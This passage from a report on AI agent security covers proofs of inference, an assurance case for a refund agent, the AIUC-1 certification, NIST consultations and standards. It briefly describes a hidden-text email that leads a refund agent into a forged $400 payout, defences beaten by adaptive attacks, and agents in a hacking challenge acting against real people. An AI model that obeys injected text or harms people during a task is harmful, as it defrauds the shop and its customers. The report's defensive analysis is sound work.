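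Newer systems are faster. Xia and colleagues list a vendor, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. They caution that comparing the reported figures directly would be misleading because the hardware and security levels differ. If the vendor's speed holds for an agent's long inputs, though, computational overhead may soon stop being the main obstacle.

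Weaker guarantees can also reduce the computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. However, its proof is larger (about 3.4 megabytes, up from 183 kilobytes), and it relies on an assumption about the model's internal values that cryptography doesn't guarantee.

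Agents are harder to check because much of their work happens on other companies' computers. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a proof for each turn that the agent received a response from the stated outside service and then processed it with the declared code. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), such a proof takes about 120 seconds. *VET Your Agent* (2025) reviews cryptographic proofs, enclaves and repeated execution by several parties, and concludes that none is enough on its own for today's agents that call a model over the internet. It considers cryptographic proofs most suitable for an agent's local tools and smaller models.

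Even a free and instant proof would not solve the shop's main problem. If the kettle email's hidden text causes the model to request $400, the provider can still validly prove that this exact model generated the request from this exact input, because the model ran correctly. The proof would usefully show a customer that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, but not that the model resists forged emails. Proofs about what an agent is *allowed* to do are different because they concern the rules around the model.

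### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case can connect the insurer's several kinds of evidence to the claim. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common format made up of claims, arguments and evidence.

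The shop might claim that in March its agent refunded no more than $50 on any order unless staff had approved more. In the assumed setting, attackers can send any email but can't log in as staff. The shop's argument is that every refund had to pass a check that enforces this rule. Each step needs its own evidence, which is invented here for illustration.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What the insurer still has to trust |
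|---|---|---|
| The check enforces the rule | Its source code, with a short proof | That the code contains the rule the shop intended |
| The shop ran this check throughout March | Attestations | The hardware maker and the cloud provider |
| The check works under attack | Testers with full control of the agent made 10,000 forbidden requests, some of them simultaneous, and the check refused them all | That the testers thought of the awkward cases |
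| Only staff could approve larger refunds | Records from the staff login system | That nobody shared a password |
| The agent gave away no money by another route | Traces for March, which match the payment provider's list | That the agent had no route the provider can't see |

The last step is the weakest because the only evidence that the agent can't issue vouchers is the shop's own description of the agent's tools. If it can, a $400 voucher would appear in neither the attested check nor the provider's list. The shop could put vouchers behind the same check, or it could limit its claim to card refunds, which would be more useful to an insurer than a broader claim with a gap in its evidence.

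Most of the 10,000 refusals add little evidence, because ordinary code handles the thousandth simple request the same way as the first. The simultaneous requests are more informative because they could expose a fault that the short proof excludes only by assumption.

Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work showing that diverse evidence need not be independent. If the same engineer wrote the check and the tests, and forgot that some customers pay in yen, both would contain the same mistake.

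Researchers have published templates for AI safety cases, including one for arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. The refund agent is able to pay out $400, so its safety case has to argue that something other than inability stops it.

The same 2026 paper on trajectory evidence points out that the usual notations leave the analyst to decide what each piece of evidence covers. A test of last year's agent can be cited for a claim about this year's without the diagram showing the error. The paper's proposed ledger requires evidence to match the particular deployment and doesn't carry results over from one deployment to another.

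Another problem is that the developer normally writes the case and chooses the claim, the setting and the tests. It has a strong incentive to stop looking for gaps once the argument seems complete, so an outside reviewer should start with what the claim leaves out. The claim in the case above, for example, doesn't cover whether the agent emailed every customer's address to a stranger, so the case would be just as strong if it had.

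### Certificates for agents

Most shops couldn't afford to build such a case, and few customers would read it. With a certificate, an auditor examines the agent and everyone else relies on the result. The main certificate designed for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

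Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process from the point of view of the first authorised auditor. A company seeking the certificate first decides which agents to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps to close them, and tests the agents for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

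Other auditors include BSI, which offers the certificate through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation. Sensiba describes the work as a review of production code, settings and logs, plus thousands of hostile prompts. This is much more than a questionnaire, but passing the prompt tests has the same limits as any other clean test result, and its value depends on whether the attacks were written for the agent being tested.

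The larger concern is financial conflicts of interest. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies oversee certifiers under some older standards. The vendor chooses the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

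AIUC argues that insurance rewards honesty. Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers track what goes wrong and can require improvements. The argument is reasonable if AIUC itself loses money when a certified agent fails. The incentive is weaker for harms the policy doesn't cover. It also works slowly for rare disasters, because a careless insurer can collect premiums for years before the first large claim.

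Schellman, the auditor, stresses that it only assesses its clients and never advises them, but AIUC both helps to fix the gaps and tests the result. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies could display the certificate in its public registry of security information. The Alliance also helped to develop AIUC-1, so its recognition isn't fully independent.

A separate certificate, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages its AI systems in general.

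| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | A particular agent and the controls around it | The company's management of AI |
| Attack tests on the agent | Yes, at least every three months | Not the purpose of the standard |
| Who approves the auditors | AIUC | Outside accreditation bodies |
| How long a certificate lasts | 12 months | Three years |

The validity periods come from *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer service agents, and from the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

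An agent can change a great deal in 12 months, or even in three. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June and the one for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If a vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, customers could rely for almost three months on results for a model they no longer use. Schellman's account of the process includes no rule for this case. A new model wouldn't affect a check written in ordinary code, but it could invalidate the results of the injection tests.

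Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify a version that only answers questions while selling another that can pay out money.

Attestation could make some of these changes visible. If the certificate listed the model version and the hashes of the agent's code and settings, a customer's software could compare them with a fresh attestation each morning. A mismatch would mean only that nobody had tested this version yet, not that the agent had become unsafe. For a model rented from another company, the customer would still need the provider's word or attestation that the version name refers to the same model as before.

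## What expert groups and standards bodies ask for first

The main certificate for AI agents comes from a company that also sells insurance for them. A public standard would give buyers something to compare it with. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts what agent security needs. The experts largely agree on what is missing, but their answers are less useful for deciding what to build first, partly because hardly anyone pressed them to set priorities.

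### Whom they asked, and how

In 2025, the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the policy research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks held a workshop for researchers from industry and universities. Participants discussed which threats worried them most, which attacks were already happening, and which security goals mattered most for protecting agents from outsiders. Nichols and colleagues wrote up the results and included the questions that guided the small-group sessions. Their write-up was not formally peer reviewed, and they warn that some of the experts may disagree with parts of it.

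The US government agency NIST invited anyone to respond to its request for information, which was open from 8 January to 9 March 2026. It particularly wanted to hear from developers, deployers and security researchers. It asked where research should focus, but did not include this among the nine questions that respondents with little time should answer first.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports over 80 substantive replies. Most of the respondents it lists sell technology or represent companies that do, and only a handful are university groups. The replies are therefore a good guide to what the industry wants, but a weaker one to what a small organisation with one agent needs.

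The official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Both answers were likely because NIST had asked about threats "unique" to agents and how far such threats were creating barriers to adoption. Someone who thought agents had only ordinary software problems would have had little reason to reply.

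The third group is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It replied to NIST and then published a brief in June, based on discussions with security experts inside and outside the Forum. Those four companies also sent NIST their own replies, and some belong to trade associations that also replied. One company's opinion can therefore appear three or four times among the replies.

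### The requests side by side

The table compares the workshop, Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of the replies, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

| | Workshop, 2025 | Replies to NIST, 2026 | Forum brief, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | A realistic test platform that any developer can use | Benchmarks made for agents, and ways to measure reliability | Standard tests of resistance to attack, and of reliability when nobody attacks |
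| Telemetry | Activity traces that are accurate and also readable | Better logging standards, and a public database of AI flaws | Monitoring that protects users' privacy |
| Assurance | Proofs of particular properties, and attestation | Enforcement outside the model, and standard assessments | Limits in ordinary code that no text can override |
| Who should build it | Left to later meetings | NIST, together with industry | Developers, deployers, toolmakers and users, each for their own part |
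| Ranked by priority | No | No common ranking | No |

The workshop's participants repeatedly came back to the test platform because they could not compare defences side by side without one. Nichols and colleagues admit that a call for standard tests sounds odd in a field with hundreds of benchmarks, but they want a platform rather than another list of attacks. It would simulate the places where agents work, such as a company network, a phone or a power grid, and other people could write tasks and attacks for it. AgentDojo's designers had the same idea on a smaller scale.

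Such a platform would be hard to build well. Realistic copies of the systems that run a power grid are difficult or impossible to obtain. A flaw in a shared platform would also affect every test that ran on it, so the platform would need the kind of audit that Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks NIST to consider enabling attack tests in "highly realistic production environments", but some agents in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge acted against real people.

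Reliability is a separate request, because an agent can fail without being attacked. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. For a shop with 1,000 emails a day, that range runs from one failure a day to one every hundred days. By the $3/n$ rule, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show the upper figure with 95% confidence, which is 300 days of the shop's email.

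Nichols and colleagues explain that nobody has built the telemetry everyone wants because it is hard to make a record that is both accurate and readable. A program around the agent can easily make an accurate record by logging every action and signing the log with a key that the agent doesn't have. But the refund agent's traces have eight entries per email, or 8,000 a day, and no manager will read them. A language model can easily summarise the log, but a summary such as "answered 1,000 emails, issued 130 refunds", which takes two seconds to read, leaves out the $400. Nichols and colleagues propose a common classification of agent actions at several levels of detail, so that a reader could open "issued 130 refunds" and see the amounts.

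Those asking for assurance mainly want it not to depend on the model. Perplexity, the Forum, and the software companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all told NIST that an agent needs at least one layer of enforcement outside the model that works the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues had reached much the same view in their December 2025 workshop paper.

The Forum's brief also repeats a rule of thumb that needs no new technology. An agent becomes much more dangerous if it can read private data, take in text from strangers and also send messages out, so a cautious designer removes one of these three abilities. The refund agent has all three. The shop could let it write only to the email address on the order, which would stop a stranger from having another customer's details sent elsewhere. But the rule doesn't cover paying out money, so it would do nothing about the $400 refund.

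### Popular remedies and tested ones

People who build and run agents know what they lack, so it is reasonable to believe rival companies when they all report having no good way to compare defences. Their agreement on a remedy is much weaker evidence that it would work, because a remedy can be popular before anyone has tested it.

Enforcement outside the model is popular and has been tested, but the replies add less to the evidence than their number suggests. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited adaptive attacks that beat existing defences more than 90% of the time. This appears to be the result from Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve defences. If so, counting it as both an experiment and expert opinion would count the same evidence twice.

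Human approval is popular too, and there is less evidence for it. Docusign, ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta all want a person to confirm an agent's most consequential actions. Docusign's example is a contract renewal worth $1 million that goes through with no checkpoint. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people learn to click "allow" without reading when agents ask for approval too often, and the Forum worries that some approval steps create only the illusion of oversight. An experiment could settle whether approval works, for instance by giving managers a day's worth of refund requests that includes a few frauds and counting how many of the frauds they catch.

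Experts can also overrate an existing remedy. The Forum's brief says that CaMeL always tracks exactly where each piece of data came from. Garby and colleagues found a program in which CaMeL loses track and labels a secret as public. CaMeL is still one of the strongest defences available, but a reader of the brief alone would think its guarantee was complete.

### Extending old frameworks

Wallsten and Oh Lam sum up the most common position in the replies as "Don't build a new regime — extend the existing one." Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and several trade associations want NIST to add agent-specific parts to the frameworks that companies already use. TechNet, one of the associations, asked for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks", Cybersecurity Dive reported. A bank that already follows NIST's catalogue of security controls has staff and auditors who know it and software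 that supports it, so a separate rulebook for agents would duplicate much of the work.

Some of the same respondents also said where the old frameworks don't fit. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the standard US definitions of a security incident don't work when an authorised agent causes the harm. If the refund agent pays out $400 by mistake, nobody has broken in, no password has leaked, and the account had permission to pay. BSA, another trade association, pointed out that agents switch between tools as they work, which makes a fixed set of permissions hard to enforce.

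Others doubt that extending existing standards can work. A reader from Hushmesh, which is developing its own security architecture, commented on NIST's August post that agents need "a new architectural foundation, not simply an evolution of IAM" (identity and access management, the systems that decide who may log in and what they may do). The reader argued that an agent is only as trustworthy as the company that runs it, including its staff, keys and servers. When agents from five companies work together, each company has to rely on the other four, and existing standards give it few ways to check whether they can be trusted.

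This objection is serious for chains of agents that span several companies, but much weaker for a shop whose single agent uses the shop's own tools. Starting from the existing frameworks therefore seems right for most current uses, provided that NIST writes the missing parts. The October guidance shows that NIST can write them, since it covers incidents without a break-in.

### Whether to settle on one identity design

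The sharpest conflict of interest concerns how to identify agents. Many people now give an agent their own password, so no one can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. NIST's August post recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. For companies, much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, for example, is a widely used standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Consumers are harder to serve because a website may be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that this layer of infrastructure is still maturing.

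Many respondents want agents to have verifiable identities, but they propose different designs. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, suggests basing a naming service for agents on them. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities". DePriest, Wang and Malnick (*NIST and AI agents*, 2026) write that the password company 1Password is developing its own architecture for agent identity and has responded to NIST's paper on the subject.

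NIST has good reason to choose a standard quickly, since every month more people get used to sharing passwords with agents. But Wallsten and Oh Lam explain why a quick choice is dangerous. All other companies will have to build for whichever design NIST picks, which gives the firm behind it a lasting advantage. Calling the standard voluntary wouldn't change this much, because courts might treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers might require it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, similarly warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

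NIST could avoid part of the problem by standardising what every design has to record and leaving the design open. For each action, the record could name the agent, the person who gave it authority, the limits of that authority and the date the authority expires. With such a record, the shop could have determined whether a refund fell under the manager's recall job or the clerk's $50 rule, which Mishra and Sharad showed can't be done from ordinary logs. GoDaddy, Okta and 1Password could still compete on everything else.

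### Why the gaps persist

The replies and reports suggest several reasons why people haven't built the things so many experts agree they want. Some of these reasons have much better support than others.

Agents change quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within three months, and AgentDojo's attacks from 2024 barely work on current models. Nichols and colleagues add that skill in attacking agents is rare and soon goes out of date. This explains why fixed attack sets age, but not why so few benchmarks state a checkable rule, since a rule such as a $50 limit on refunds means the same thing whichever model runs the agent.

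The most useful data is private. Gray Swan withholds nearly all the successful attacks found in its second competition, and companies seldom publish their agents' traces. NIST posted every reply to its consultation without redaction and advised respondents to leave out confidential information, so a company with a year of attack logs could describe them only in general terms.

The reasons given for the secrecy are mostly asserted without evidence. Nichols and colleagues plausibly suggest that rivals could work out a company's training methods from detailed logs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, told NIST that fear of antitrust enforcement may discourage competitors from working together on agents' weaknesses. That fear may limit some kinds of sharing, but it hasn't stopped Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind from paying for prizes in the same attack competition.

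Another explanation is that shared infrastructure earns nobody much money or credit. A test platform helps every developer, including those who paid nothing towards it. The evidence is indirect. The workshop's organisers left for later the question of which critical tasks companies are unlikely to turn into products, so they suspected the problem but did not measure it. Shahriar and colleagues found that most benchmarks appear in only one paper, which fits this explanation but would also be expected in a young field where everyone is trying something new.

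There is some evidence that reporting duties are weak. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government, but they are voluntary, and the White House task force was still designing its own reporting process that month. It is unknown how many more incidents mandatory reporting would reveal, since developers can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

Finally, vendors gain if their own design becomes the standard, and several respondents lobbied for the approach they sell. Wallsten and Oh Lam predict that the winner would have a lasting advantage, but they do not claim that standards will harm competition. They think the market is currently too fragmented for one company to dictate the framework. They also give no evidence that rivalry between vendors has delayed a standard, so it is better treated as a risk for the next few years than as a cause of delay so far.

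### What NIST had delivered by December 2026

When CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, it set three aims: standards led by industry, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. It promised guidelines and other results "in the months ahead". By early December 2026, NIST's work on agents included the following:

- **Security controls.** NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its catalogue of controls to AI. It began with a concept paper in August 2025. The one detailed document so far, an outline from January 2026, covers predictive AI. As of 20 October, the versions for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals.
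- **Identity.** Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed it with the August post and a second one by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. It also plans an online resource hub and further publications.
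- **Incidents.** Besides the voluntary practices, NIST published a report on its May workshop. The report lists an update of NIST's incident response guidelines as future work, along with working out which duties fall to developers, deployers and users.
- **Vocabulary.** On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. Comments are open until 18 December.

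The taxonomy may be the most useful of these for researchers, because a shared name for each attack is a first step towards comparable success rates. The shop would benefit most from the controls for a single agent, which could specify what to put between the model and the payment system and give an auditor a list to check. NIST first proposed the overlays in August 2025 but has not yet published a draft of the single-agent one.

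None of these documents is a shared benchmark, a format for agent logs or a set of requirements that an outsider could certify compliance with. This is unsurprising after less than a year, because consultation is slow and there are 600 responses to read. But companies are already deploying agents, and those that want agent-specific requirements still have to get them from vendors, private certifiers or their own engineers.
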